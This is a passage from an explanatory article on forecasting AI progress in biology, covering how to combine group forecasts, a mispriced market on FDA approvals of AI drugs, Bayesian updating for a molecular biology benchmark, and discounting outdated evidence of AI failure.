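One way to combine the groups' forecasts is to ask each group about the part of the question it knows. Suppose the question is whether AI will at least double novices' success rate in a laboratory trial in 2028. AI researchers might see a 70% chance that models will by then give correct advice at nearly every step. Biologists might put the chance of doubling at 40% if the advice is that good and 10% if it isn't. The combined forecast is then 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 10%, or 31%. If superforecasters who consider the whole question say 15%, the simple average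 of the two forecasts is 23%. Any group that has scored better on similar questions should get more weight.

Mayland points out that forecasters may disagree because they have seen different information or read the question differently. A badly defined question can produce "100 people forecasting 100 different questions", and the median of those answers means little. It is therefore better for people to forecast privately, share their evidence and their reading of the question, and then forecast again. The private round keeps them from copying the group.

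A crowd's forecast can be unreasonable. In July 2025, traders on the Manifold market put the chance that the FDA would approve more than 100 AI-generated drugs by the end of 2030 at 5%. Haque's team found only about 117 AI-enabled drugs in trials at the time, most of them at an early stage. Nearly all of them would have to succeed, and much faster than usual. The market was very small, so few people had a reason to correct the forecast.

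### When the procedure raises an estimate

The procedure often raises the estimate for computer-based scores, so it doesn't support marking down every claim about AI, a habit that readers may form after seeing many exaggerated ones.

Suppose a sceptic gives a 40% chance that an AI model will score at least 65% on SecureBio's Molecular Biology Capabilities Test by the end of 2027. The outcome depends only on a test score, so it doesn't require a successful lab experiment or a regulator's decision. Past forecasts of AI test scores have more often been too low than too high. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60% in mid-2026, four points more than a version of GPT-5.5 that SecureBio tested in April. Such a quick gain is perhaps three times as likely if a model will reach 65% by the deadline as if none will. Tripling the odds raises them from 0.67 to 2, which raises the forecast from 40% to 67%.

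Companies have released newer models since then, so the forecaster should first check whether one has already passed 65%. The forecast could still fail for reasons unrelated to whether AI is useful in a laboratory, such as faulty questions that limit the highest possible score or models that refuse to answer too many questions.

Evidence that AI failed at something goes out of date much faster than evidence that it succeeded. Mayland says of Google DeepMind's mathematical work that the AI is "not going to get worse". If a model has written a working phage genome, later models can probably do it too. But if the models of mid-2025 gave novices bad advice about molecular cloning, that is weak evidence of how a model released 18 months later would do.

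The factor for an old failure should therefore move towards 1, the value that leaves the odds unchanged. A factor of 0.67 is reasonable for the laboratory trial when forecasting the models it tested. For the models of late 2026, 0.85 might be fairer, which would lower a 50% estimate only to 46%. Evidence about the biology stays relevant for longer. Human cells still take about a day to divide, and a 52-week trial still takes at least 52 weeks, whichever model designed the drug. Forecasters should record the model and date beside each finding about AI, and look for a newer test before using a failure more than a year old to lower an estimate.
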